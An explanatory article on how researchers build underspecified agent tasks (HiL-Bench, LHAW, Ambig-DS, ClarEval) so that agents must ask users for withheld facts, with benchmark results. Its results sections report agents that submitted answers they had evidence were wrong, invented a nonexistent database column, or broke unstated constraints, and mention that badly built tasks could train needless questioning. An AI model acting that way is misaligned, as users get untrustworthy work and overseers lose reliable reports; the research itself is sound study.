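# Deliberately underspecified training tasks that make asking the user necessary

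## What is a deliberately underspecified training task, and why use one?

In a deliberately underspecified training task, the builders withhold a fact that an AI agent needs and give that fact to a user, usually a simulated one. The agent can complete the task correctly only by asking the user. Builders use these tasks because people leave things out of their requests, and language models tend to pick one interpretation and proceed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes the result as confidently wrong answers.

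An agent is given a database of motor races and asked for the number of "quick pit stops". The person asking has a duration threshold in mind, say 25 seconds, but it doesn't appear in the request, the tables or the documentation. If the agent assumes 30 seconds, it will still return a number, and that number will look as plausible as the right one. This example comes from HiL-Bench, a set of test tasks that Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI and described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026). The task would be complete if the request stated the 25-second threshold. Without it, the task is underspecified and has one gap, called a "blocker" in HiL-Bench. The threshold is the withheld information.

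### Agents, rollouts and rewards

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands it writes. The harness adds each command's output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. For the pit-stop request, the agent might list the tables, read the column descriptions, try a query in the database language SQL, and then submit a final query.

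An agent's tools may include an ask tool, which sends a question to the user. Commercial coding agents already have one, called AskUserQuestion in Claude Code. The model can call it at any point, and the harness then halts the agent until the user replies, as Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar tool, ask_user. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes clarifying questions, which seek missing information such as which database a new project should use, from requests for permission, such as consent to delete files. Underspecified tasks train agents to ask clarifying questions.

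The training is usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the trainer updates the model's parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. A complete attempt, from the request to the submitted answer, is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the finished result, such as 1 if the final query returns the right count of pit stops and 0 otherwise. In a common version of the method, the trainer runs a group of rollouts on the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

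This training takes far more conversations than people would sit through, so a second language model plays the user. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use a simple version of this setup in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They split a very detailed description of a picture into separate details, delete some, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The simulated user keeps the full description and answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description of the picture, and its reward is the share of the deleted details that this description contains. Because the builders chose which details to delete, they know exactly what good questions should recover.

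### Why ordinary tasks give little reason to ask

Suppose the request had been "count the pit stops shorter than 25 seconds". A rollout would end with the same count whether or not the agent asked the user a question. An outcome reward would therefore not favour asking, and if the agent had a limited number of steps, the reward would tend to discourage it, because a question uses up a step.

Accidental gaps in a task do not help much either. If the grading program checks for a value of 25 seconds and the request omits it, an agent that happens to guess 25 earns the same reward as one that asked. Elfeki and colleagues make this criticism of the standard programming and database benchmarks, which supply full specifications and score only the result. Accidental gaps can even do harm in training, because most training environments include no one to answer questions, so guessing is the only behaviour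 that earns a reward on an incomplete task.

So the builders must both put someone in the environment who can answer questions and make sure that guessing almost never works.

### Which gaps make asking necessary

HiL-Bench contains 1,131 gaps of three types. In 42% of them, a required value is missing, as with the pit stops. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request to filter for "countries in the Middle East", since users could reasonably disagree about which countries to include. *LHAW* (2026), another project that removes information from long tasks, gives the everyday example of "Send the report to the team" in a company with more than one team. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that then names schools in the south.

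The line between missing and ambiguous information is not sharp. "Quick" could pass for an ambiguous word with many readings. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes text as ambiguous when it supports several reasonable interpretations, and information as missing when the text omits a key requirement. Across its 48 tasks, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether the information concerned the task's goal, context or constraints.

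For training, the more important distinction is whether the agent could have found the missing information itself, since a fact left out of the request may still be in a file. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. A specification the manager forgot to mention may be in the records of earlier orders, or only in the manager's head. Similarly, a programmer's intentions are sometimes already clear from the tests or the issue history.

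An agent cannot know in advance which situation it is in, but it can learn something by searching. In Wang and colleagues' model, every failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pit-stop threshold is somewhere in the documentation, and that one search has an 80% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. The chance falls to about 13% after one failure and about 3% after two, so a sensible agent searches once, perhaps twice, before asking the user.

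An agent can also avoid asking a question by guessing the answer. Elfeki and colleagues reject any gap that an experienced developer would fill correctly from habit, such as retrying a failed connection three times or using network port 8080. A missing threshold for quick pit stops is an acceptable gap only if no conventional figure exists. Asking is therefore necessary when the agent can neither find the fact nor reliably guess it, whether the information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

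### What a question is worth

Necessity is the extreme case of a more general idea. Decision theorists have written since the 1960s about the value of information, meaning how much better a decision turns out, on average, if one learns something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to agents and their users. For a possible question *q* they calculate

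$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b) \;-\; c$$

Here *b* is the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and *V(b)* is the expected result of the best action given those beliefs. Each *y* is a possible answer with probability *p(y)*, *V(b<sub>y</sub>)* is the expected result once the agent has heard that answer, and *c* is the penalty for asking. The net value of asking is the expected result after the answer, minus the expected result now, minus *c*, and the agent should ask if this value is positive.

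In the pit-stop example, the agent gives 25 seconds a probability of 40%, 20 seconds 30%, 30 seconds 20%, and all other figures together 10%. A correct count scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the agent acts without asking, it uses 25 seconds and its expected score is 0.4. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it will get the count right whatever the figure is, so its expected score is 1. Asking raises the expected score by 0.6, so it is clearly worthwhile if the penalty for bothering the user is 0.1.

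Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that 25 seconds is right, because a neighbouring report uses that figure. The gain from asking shrinks to 0.05, which is too little to justify the question, so the agent should run the query without asking. But if the right count is worth 10 instead of 1, the same 5% of doubt raises the gain to 0.5, and asking is worthwhile again. Dong and colleagues therefore object to the simpler rule of asking whenever confidence falls below some fixed level, because no single level suits both minor and serious mistakes. In a guessing game that mixed animals (1 point each) with medical diagnoses (10 points each), their calculation scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned fixed level.

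The value of a clarifying question also depends on what the result is for. M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. Ordinarily neither question matters more than the other, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the one about the table matters much more.

Answering a question takes the user effort, interrupts them and slows the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. Wang and colleagues add that one person may be overseeing several agents, so a question that an agent could have settled by searching may delay one that only the person can answer.

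Builders of an underspecified task push the formula's expected result without an answer towards zero and keep the expected result with the answer high. HiL-Bench admits a task only if reference models pass it at most 5% of the time without the ask tool, and if at least one model comes close to 90% with every answer supplied. Nearly all of the reward therefore depends on the questions the model asks.

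The calculation is more complicated when a task has several gaps. Suppose there are three, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each, and only a fully correct result counts. One answer raises its chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01, a gain of 0.009 for a penalty of 0.1, so an agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask. Asking all three questions raises the chance to 1 for a total penalty of 0.3. M R and colleagues make the general point that a question can be valuable because it makes later questions worthwhile. Reinforcement learning scores whole rollouts, so it can credit such a sequence, provided that some rollouts happen to contain all three questions.

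Dong and colleagues have the agent do the calculation on the spot, without training. Their method needs a list of the things the user might want, a score for each outcome, and questions with a fixed set of answers. It therefore suits a choice among three flights much better than a half-finished change to a large codebase, where it is more practical to train the agent to ask at about the right moments.

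### How models do without this training

HiL-Bench measures fairly directly how far models were from that habit in early 2026. It has 300 tasks, half database questions and half software engineering, each with three to five gaps. Elfeki and colleagues tested four leading models with all the withheld information supplied at the start, and again with the gaps in place and a tool for asking questions. Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded. The last two columns show the share of gaps that the model asked about and the share of its questions that addressed a gap.

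| Domain | Model | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, ask tool | Gaps found | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% |
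| Software | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% |

Pass rates understate how well the models asked, because leaving even one gap unresolved fails the whole task. An agent that found 80% of gaps, independently of one another, would find all four in a four-gap task only about 41% of the time on one attempt. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure of asking, but it was also low. No model found more than 62% on database tasks or 39% on software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, though these tasks had four gaps on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but more than half of its questions didn't address a gap.

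Most of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts working. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the ask tool but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it found fell from 63% to 11%. In the pit-stop request, for example, "quick" seems clear until the agent looks through the tables and finds that nothing in them marks a stop as quick.

The models did various things instead of asking. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to filter for "stable economic conditions". It built its query on a column called economic_resilience, even though the documentation stated that this column did not exist in the production database. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. It had 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up while the ask tool was available. A language model judge classified 8 of these as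 cases where the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong and still submitted it. The sample is small, but it suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result on other software tasks. Models had difficulty telling complete instructions from underspecified ones, but when they interacted with the user, they obtained vital information and their performance rose by up to 74% compared with not interacting.

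Researchers are interested in training agents to ask because telling them to ask has had mixed results. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (*HiL-Dynamics*, May 2026) tested such instructions on HiL-Bench tasks with commercial harnesses. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53% when they told it that it must ask and would otherwise fail. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions they found. One rule that helped Claude Code forbade it to rely even on implicit answers in the codebase. That is harmless on HiL-Bench, where the withheld facts are never in the codebase, but in daily work it would make the agent ask users many questions that their own files answer. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with prompts, as their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Elfeki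 and colleagues trained a smaller open model by rewarding its questions, with some success.

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. The top scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, on 5 December 2026 were 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.33 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.00 for Grok 4.7, with GPT 6 Astra at 65.32 and Gemini 4 Argon at 62.00. These appear to be pass rates over both domains with the ask tool. They are not strictly comparable with the paper's figures, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper's combined ranking. On the leaderboard alone, though, Claude's score doubled from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2. Better programming can explain only a small part of that gain, because Opus 4.6 already solved about 80% of the tasks when given all the information.

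Other tests from late 2026 are less encouraging. In October Huang and colleagues published 20,160 runs with models that included GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. When they blurred or removed a task's constraints, such as which files the agent may not open, the agents finished the work only 2.1 percentage points less often but kept within the intended constraints 73 points less often. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Based on those questions, Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have rescued much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the violations. Unlike a missing goal, which usually leaves an agent stuck, a missing prohibition may create no obstacle that would prompt a question.

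The HiL-Bench scores may also somewhat overstate the newer models' abilities. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations. The leaderboard doesn't record training methods, so the rise in scores during 2026 isn't enough evidence that underspecified training tasks caused it.

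## How is a complete task turned into one with a hidden gap?

Builders usually start from a task that already works and remove part of its instructions or make them vaguer. If they collected vague requests from real people instead, they would have to find out what each person wanted and create a new way to score the results.

A complete task already has a scoring method, which can still be used after a detail is removed from the request. For example, a grading program that compares the agent's count of pit stops with the count for 25 seconds still works when the request no longer mentions 25. The builders also know exactly what they withheld, and they can run agents on both the original and the altered task to measure how much the gap hurts performance.

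Starting from a complete task also helps to distinguish failures caused by missing information from those caused by a lack of skill. For its software tasks, *LHAW* accepted a task only if three reference models had each solved the complete version at least once in three attempts. This rule and a requirement of at least three relevant tests per task cut 731 candidates to 100. Without such a rule, an agent might fail the edited version only because the task was too hard.

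One drawback is that the original answer is right only by convention. Someone who asks for "quick" pit stops could reasonably mean 30 seconds, but an agent that uses 30 fails because the original request said 25. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) openly accept this for the data-science tasks in *Ambig-DS*. They expect an agent to notice that a request has more than one reading and ask, not to work out which reading the original had.

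Another drawback of using well-known tasks is that a model that saw the original during its training may fill the gap from memory. Scale Labs therefore took the software tasks for HiL-Bench from the SWE-Bench Pro collection instead of the older SWE-Bench Verified, because leading models had memorised many of the problems in the older set.

Researchers have trained models on three of the constructions below: HiL-Bench, the image descriptions of M R and colleagues, and a set of expert writing tasks. The others have so far been used only as tests, but the same edits would produce training tasks.

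### Cutting pieces out of the instructions

The most general method is the one in *LHAW*, which works on any task with written instructions. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the instructions and marks the segments that could be missing. A segment is a single piece of information, such as a file name or a threshold. The model assigns each one to one of four dimensions:

- Goal: what to produce, and what counts as finished.
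- Constraint: thresholds, methods and other rules for doing it.
- Input: which file, database or system to use.
- Context: background knowledge, such as a company's rule for overtime pay.

The researchers derived these categories by going through 33 office tasks and noting which kinds of missing information made agents fail or produce differing results.

The model then gives each segment two scores, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures what happens if the agent uses a wrong value. It is 1 if the task fails, 0.5 if the result is only partly right and 0 if the difference is cosmetic. Guessability measures whether the agent could recover the right value without being told. It is 0 if that is impossible, 0.5 if the agent might discover the value by looking around, and 1 if the value is obvious. The two scores combine into a priority:

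$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

One office task asks the agent to work out the April payroll. The agent must take attendance records from one file and salary rates from another, calculate each employee's earnings, and save them in a spreadsheet with a specified name and two specified columns. Three segments of the task might score as follows. The attendance file's values come from *LHAW*, and the other two rows are illustrations that follow its scoring rules.

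| Segment | Dimension | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the new file, april-payroll.xlsx | Goal | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| Attendance file, april-attendance-data.csv | Input | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Column heading "Name" | Goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |

The name of the new file has the highest priority, because the grading program checks for that exact name and the agent can't learn it from the folder. The attendance file is just as critical, but the agent may well find it by listing the folder's contents. A segment with a guessability of 1 has a priority of 0, however critical it is.

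Each score has only three levels, so the priority can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and many segments tie. The scores are also one model's estimates. Builders can improve them by showing the model a successful run of the task and the list of points the grader checks. The model recorded that the agent first used the attendance file 15% of the way through the run and that two of the grader's checks depended on it. Even so, the ranking only helps builders choose which edits to try on agents.

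Next, the model rewrites the instructions without the chosen segment. It can delete the segment, replace it with something vague, or replace it with a generic phrase. The builders tell it to catch every occurrence, keep the sentences natural and leave the formatting alone. In a task about formatting a spreadsheet, for example, the model removed both the header colour and the cell alignment from the instructions.

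| Version | Header colour | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sky blue (#87CEEB) | Values horizontally centred in their cells |
| Deleted | Change the background colour | Make sure all values "are in their cells" |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | Values centred in their cells |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | Values "suitably aligned" |

Deletion has made the second instruction pointless, because values are always in their cells, and an attentive reader would suspect a missing word. Agents might learn to look for such damage instead of missing information, which is a separate problem. The vague wording shows that the user has a particular blue in mind. The generic wording is less clearly a gap, because people who ask for "an appropriate color" are often happy to let someone else choose. An agent that picks a pale grey has arguably done what it was told. If training penalizes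 that choice, the agent may learn to ask about decisions that users meant to delegate.

The vague versions were the hardest. Across roughly 230 edited office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the tasks with deletions, 27.5% of those with generic wording and 19.2% of those with vague wording. *LHAW* suggests that phrases like "the file" lead to confident but wrong assumptions, whereas missing information may be easier to notice. Its 285 published tasks nevertheless use only deletion, with one or two segments removed at a time.

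Deletion can also go wrong by leaving a request that is still complete. If the model deletes the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, what remains is a request for all users. A sensible agent would answer it without asking anything, and its answer would fail the original test. The builders have to find and discard such cases.

A second problem is that the same information often appears in more than one place. In one published version of the payroll task, the model deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings but left the two input files and the column heading "Total Earnings". The agent is supposed to ask which calculation to perform, but most people could work that out from the heading. *LHAW* edits only the instructions, so agents can still use anything that the files or folders also reveal. It relies on trial runs to find out which gaps agents can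 fill in this way.

### Editing the agent's surroundings as well

HiL-Bench's annotators, who are experts in software or databases, edit both the request and the environment. In a software task, they can change the codebase. In a database task, they can change the column descriptions, the notes on business rules and even the data.

The mix of missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictions depends on the kind of work. Contradictions, for example, make up 31% of the gaps in software tasks but only 13% in database tasks.

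To make a value missing, an annotator has to remove it everywhere it appears. "Count the pit stops shorter than 25 seconds" becomes "count the quick pit stops", and the annotator also has to delete any definition of "quick" from the business notes. To make a request ambiguous, the annotator has to word it so that several readings fit the data. One HiL-Bench task uses the term "dominance rating", which could refer to several numeric fields in the database, including an overall score and combinations of other attributes.

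Contradictions are different because the annotator adds information. In one software task, a program reports security vulnerabilities, each with a confidence level that it affects a given product. The description of the expected behaviour requires showing only the highest confidence level for each vulnerability, but another requirement is to keep every level that applies. A complete version would have only one of these rules, and the agent can't tell which one the user would drop.

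Scale Labs also requires that the answer to one gap not reveal the answer to another, so that each needs its own question. Each gap must have a single exact answer, such as a particular separator character rather than "an appropriate separator". The answer must not appear anywhere the agent can look. For software tasks, the builders compress the record of earlier changes to the code, since an agent could otherwise recover the original text from it.

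The edited request still has to look like something a colleague might write. Annotators may not leave visible markers such as "TODO" or "REDACTED", or add a requirement so odd that no reasonable engineer would have thought of it. Each task then goes through five or six rounds of human review.

Editing the environment can invalidate the original scoring, because changing a database can alter the correct answer to a query and changing a codebase can break its tests. A program therefore checks that the reference solution still passes every required test. For database tasks, it also checks that the reference query returns at least one row. If the correct result were an empty table, the grader would accept any wrong query that also returned no rows.

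For each gap, the annotators record a description, the exact answer and differently worded questions an agent might ask about it. The simulated user relies on this record to recognise relevant questions.

### Hiding a random number of details

M R and colleagues wanted to create many tasks with varying amounts of missing information, without human editing. They started with long descriptions that people wrote for photographs. For each detail in a description, a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writes a sentence that makes sense by itself, estimates the detail's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, and writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a later description contains the detail.

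The researchers started with 2,000 descriptions and kept only the 479 that yielded at least 20 details. For each of these, a program picks a whole number from 1 to 15, each equally likely, and hides that many details. It draws them one at a time, with each detail's chance proportional to its importance. The program treats any importance below 0.05 as 0.05, so any detail can be hidden. On average, each description loses 7.9 details. The language model then writes a request of one to three sentences that contains all the remaining details and none of the hidden ones.

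One of the photographs shows a yellow road sign that warns of horse-drawn vehicles. The program hid 8 of the 22 details in its description, including these:

| Hidden detail | Importance | Question for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| The sign has a black horse and buggy on it | 0.9 | Does the sign feature a black horse and buggy? |
| The background is a blue sky | 0.7 | Is the background a blue sky? |
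| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | Is the sign weathered? |
| There is a tree in the scene | 0.5 | Is a tree present? |

While both were still available, the program was 1.8 times as likely to pick the horse and buggy as the tree (0.9 ÷ 0.5). The finished request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a tall dark pole, with shadows and reflections on it and two birds on a light pole nearby. It reads like a full description, and nothing in it suggests the sign has a picture.

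Some of these gaps are easier to ask about than others. The request mentions the sign, so an assistant can ask what is on it or what condition it is in. The request doesn't mention a tree, so the assistant has to ask a broader question, such as what is in the background, and the answer may not include the tree.

The number of hidden details varies from 1 to 15 so that the assistant cannot rely on asking a fixed number of questions. If every request lacked exactly five details, the assistant could learn to ask five questions and stop, whatever the request said.

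However, M R and colleagues' training method limited what the assistant could learn from this variation. The program ended the conversation after the assistant had asked one question per hidden detail, or sooner if the simulated user ran out of patience. The assistant therefore practiced choosing questions for requests with small and large gaps, but not deciding when it had asked enough. The trained assistants tended to stop too early when the researchers later left that decision to them.

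### Hiding whole parts of a task

If the source material already has separate parts, builders can hide some of them without rewriting anything. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with DOLOMITES, a collection of 519 writing task templates from 266 professionals in 25 fields, including law, medicine and civil engineering. Each task has an objective, a procedure, some input material and a specification of the output. The model being trained sees the objective and the input, while the simulated user keeps the procedure and the output specification.

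One task is to write a plan for teaching mathematics to a Year 2 class. The complete version includes everything the teacher supplied. The underspecified version keeps the objective, the relevant parts of the national curriculum and an assessment of what the children already know, such as that most of them can add and subtract up to 10. It omits the requirement that the plan have three sections: step-by-step teaching, quick quizzes during the lesson, and reasoning activities for children at different levels.

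A language model judge then uses the output specification as a checklist, and the score is the share of items that the finished text satisfies. The model is therefore graded on the same hidden requirements it should ask about.

The split is based on the idea that people usually state what they want and hand over their material, but leave out conventions they follow without thinking. That is plausible for a teacher or a lawyer. The method also introduces no clumsy sentences, since nobody edits the text.

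On the other hand, it always hides the same two parts, so asking about the required format or the usual way of doing the work is worthwhile in every task. A model could learn to ask these questions out of habit, without examining the request. Some of what is hidden can also be guessed. GPT-4o met between 40% and 46% of the requirements, depending on the field, without asking any questions.

### Leaving two answers open

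In the tasks so far, the request is usually missing something. Stoisser and colleagues instead arrange the data so that two answers look equally good. They use prediction competitions, in which an agent receives a table of past examples, trains a statistical model on it and submits predictions for new cases. In 51 tasks, they hide which column is the target, the one the agent has to predict.

One of these competitions asks for the number of bicycles that people will rent in each hour. In the original, the instructions say to predict "count", the training table has a column of that name, and so does the sample submission. The edited version differs as follows:

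| Part of the task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Predict the count | Predict the value |
| Target column | count | val_1 |
| Decoy column | None | val_2 |
| Other columns | season, weather, humidity and so on | f_01, f_02, f_03 and so on |
| Sample submission | datetime, count | datetime, prediction |

Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the instructions. Making the decoy column takes more work, because an agent could immediately dismiss a column of random numbers. Stoisser and colleagues choose a set of columns that are only weakly related to the real target, put them on a common scale, and add them up to give each row a score. Then they sort the rows by score and assign the real target's values in the same order, so the smallest value goes to the row with the lowest score, the next smallest to the next row, and so on.

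A table with four rows, and invented numbers, shows the result:

| Row | Real target | Score from other columns | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 25 |
| B | 40 | −1.2 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 0.9 | 40 |
| D | 5 | 0.1 | 10 |

Both columns contain the values 5, 10, 25 and 40. Their averages, ranges and distributions are identical, so an agent cannot use these to tell which column is real.

The decoy comes directly from other columns in the table, so it could still be easy enough to predict that an agent would recognize it. The researchers therefore add random noise and adjust the amount until a standard statistical model predicts both columns about equally well. The two prediction scores were within 0.02 of each other in 29 of the 51 tasks and within 0.10 in 44. In the other seven, the difference was as large as about 0.30, and an agent that compared the columns carefully might find a clue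 to which one is the decoy.

They also shuffle the labels, so the real target is val_1 in 31 tasks and val_2 in 20. An agent that always chose val_1 would be right 61% of the time. This imbalance would matter more in training than in a test.

The bicycle task also shows how difficult it is to disguise a famous dataset. The original table had separate columns for casual and registered riders as well as the total. Gemini 3 Flash treated val_1 and val_2 as the casual and registered riders, added them and predicted the sum. This third reading was wrong, and the edit had not been designed to create it.

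In another 61 competitions, Stoisser and colleagues remove only the scoring rule. One task is to say whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The original instructions state that the score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a cactus gets a higher value than a randomly chosen one without. The edited instructions mention only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task".

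The omission matters because the scoring rule determines what the agent should submit. Under the original rule, the agent should submit probabilities, so that a photograph with a 90% chance of containing a cactus ranks above one with a 60% chance. If the score were the share of correct answers, a yes or no for each photograph would be enough. An agent that submits yes or no under the original rule is likely to lose points, because its answers don't distinguish the 90% photograph from the 60% one.

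### Gaps in programming problems

Programming tasks suit this kind of editing because tests can check the finished code automatically. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) use short, self-contained problems so that an agent's questions don't depend on how well it navigates a large codebase. They report using GPT-4o to write three versions of each of 750 problems, 2,250 in all.

Suppose a problem gives a list of names and asks for a function that sorts them by length, with names of equal length in alphabetical order. The first underspecified version omits the goal, so it describes the list but doesn't say what to do with it. The second omits a technical condition, here the rule for names of equal length. The third replaces a precise term with a vague one, so "by length" becomes "in a suitable order".

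Such a gap matters only if the tests cover it. If no test includes two names of the same length, an agent can ignore the missing rule and still pass. The tests that come with a complete problem may not have been written to check the detail that a builder later removes.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues use larger tasks in Ambig-SWE, a set of 500 underspecified tasks based on real software tickets. The agent can explore a codebase, as a programmer would. By comparing these tasks with the complete tickets, the researchers can also study separately whether an agent detects the gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer.

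### Labour, realism and difficulty

| Construction | Who makes the edit | What changes | What builders can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LHAW* | Language model | Instructions | Number of segments, way of removing them |
| HiL-Bench | Human experts | Instructions and environment | Number and type of gaps |
| M R and colleagues | Language model and random draw | Image description | Number of hidden details |
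| Huang and colleagues | Fixed rule | Which parts the model sees | Very little |
| Stoisser and colleagues | Program and language model | Instructions, and in some tasks the data | Plausibility of the decoy |
| ClarEval | Language model | Problem statement | Type of gap |

Human editing limits how many tasks builders can make. HiL-Bench has only 300. A language model can produce candidates much faster, and *LHAW* got 233 from 13 office tasks. But many of these are closely related, since they are the same 13 tasks with different pieces missing. Automatic editing also still requires people. For ClarEval, three senior engineers reviewed the rewritten problems, and about 12% had to be discarded or rewritten. Stoisser and colleagues also had people review their tasks, and they rejected 37 of the 149 competitions they considered.

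The evidence on realism is thin. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of the ClarEval problems sounded, along with real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited problems averaged 4.12 and the real ones 4.25. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample could easily have been too small to detect a modest one. The ratings also measure only how natural the requests sound, and a request can sound natural while omitting something that no real person would omit.

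The road sign request, for example, mentions reflections on the sign but not the horse and buggy, which most people would probably mention first. This follows from the method of M R and colleagues, who deliberately hide important details more often. They themselves observe that people don't omit details at random and often leave out what seems obvious to them. The priority formula in *LHAW* similarly favours hiding facts that are both critical and impossible to guess. Hiding these facts makes asking necessary, but some of them are also the ones a careful user would take the most trouble to state. HiL-Bench's annotators can use their judgement about which omissions are realistic, and this is perhaps the best reason to pay them.

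Ambig-DS deliberately gives up some realism. Few companies would label two columns val_1 and val_2 and ask for a prediction of "the value". Stoisser and colleagues say their tasks don't capture the messiness of real data work, where several kinds of ambiguity occur together. But because they changed only one thing, they can be fairly sure that it caused a drop in an agent's score.

Hiding more information can make a task harder to finish without necessarily making the gap harder to notice. On tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 60.5% of those with one missing segment and 38.7% of those with two when it had no one to ask. With an ask tool, its pass rates were 73.7% and 80.6%, so it did better on the tasks with more missing. The same was true of three of the other four models. The two groups contained different tasks and the samples were small, so the reversal may be partly chance.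 *LHAW* suggests that the user had more to contribute when two segments were missing. A request with two missing segments may also look more obviously incomplete. If so, builders who want to train agents to notice subtle gaps would do better to make one important fact vague than to delete several.

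## How do builders check that the task cannot be finished without asking?

Removing a fact from a request doesn't guarantee that an agent needs to ask for it, so builders run agents on the edited task with nobody there to answer questions. If an agent still succeeds, the edit didn't make asking necessary. If every agent fails, the builders have to find out why, because agents would also fail a broken task.

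Suppose someone edits the request to count pit stops shorter than 25 seconds. The edit could fail in five ways:

- The agent infers the figure from context, because another sentence describes stops of 25 seconds or more as slow.
- The agent finds it in the files, where an old saved query filters at 25 seconds.
- The agent remembers it, because the model saw the original question in a public benchmark during its training.
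- The agent guesses it from a few options, because the documentation mentions only two thresholds, 20 and 25 seconds.
- The agent solves a different task, because the edit left "count the pit stops", which is a complete request with another answer.

An agent can pass a task without asking if it can infer the missing information, find it by searching, recall it from memory, or guess it. In other tasks, the agent fails for not asking even though its answer is correct. Training on such a task would teach a model to question requests that are already complete.

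### HiL-Bench's seven criteria

Scale Labs tries to prevent these failures before running any agents. Its reviewers check every gap against seven criteria and reject any that violates even one. In the table, the examples for independence and contamination are invented.

| Criterion | What the gap must satisfy | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | It could plausibly arise in real work | Standard library functions with arbitrary new names |
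| Criticality | A solution that ignores it is wrong or unusable | A detail that a minor polish would fix |
| Objectivity | It has one exact answer | "Use an appropriate separator" |
| Vast search space | The agent can't guess the answer or find it by trying options | A common default, such as port 8080 |
| Independence | Its answer doesn't reveal the answer to another gap | One reply that settles both the "quick" and the "slow" threshold |
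| No contamination | The agent can't infer the answer from anything it can see | A test that contains the missing timeout |
| Non-contrived | It grows out of the existing task | A requirement no reasonable engineer would think of |

The search-space criterion requires a very large range of possible answers only when a value is missing, such as an exact colour code or a timeout in milliseconds. Ambiguous and contradictory gaps meet the criterion if several readings, or only two for some contradictions, are plausible and nothing favours one of them.

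HiL-Bench tasks have three to five gaps, which makes them harder to finish by guessing than a task with one gap. If a task had three gaps with two equally likely answers each, an agent that guessed would get all three right one time in eight. Over three attempts, it would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. If the gaps weren't independent and one answer settled two of them, the chance per attempt would double to one in four. Even one in eight is too high, so the criteria alone can't guarantee that asking is necessary.

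### The two automatic tests

In HiL-Bench's necessity check, reference models may pass a task at most 5% of the time without the ask tool. For a single task, this usually means that no attempt may succeed, since one success in twelve attempts would be 8%. The check catches tasks that models can finish by inferring, searching for, remembering or guessing the missing information, and the builders don't need to know which of these happened.

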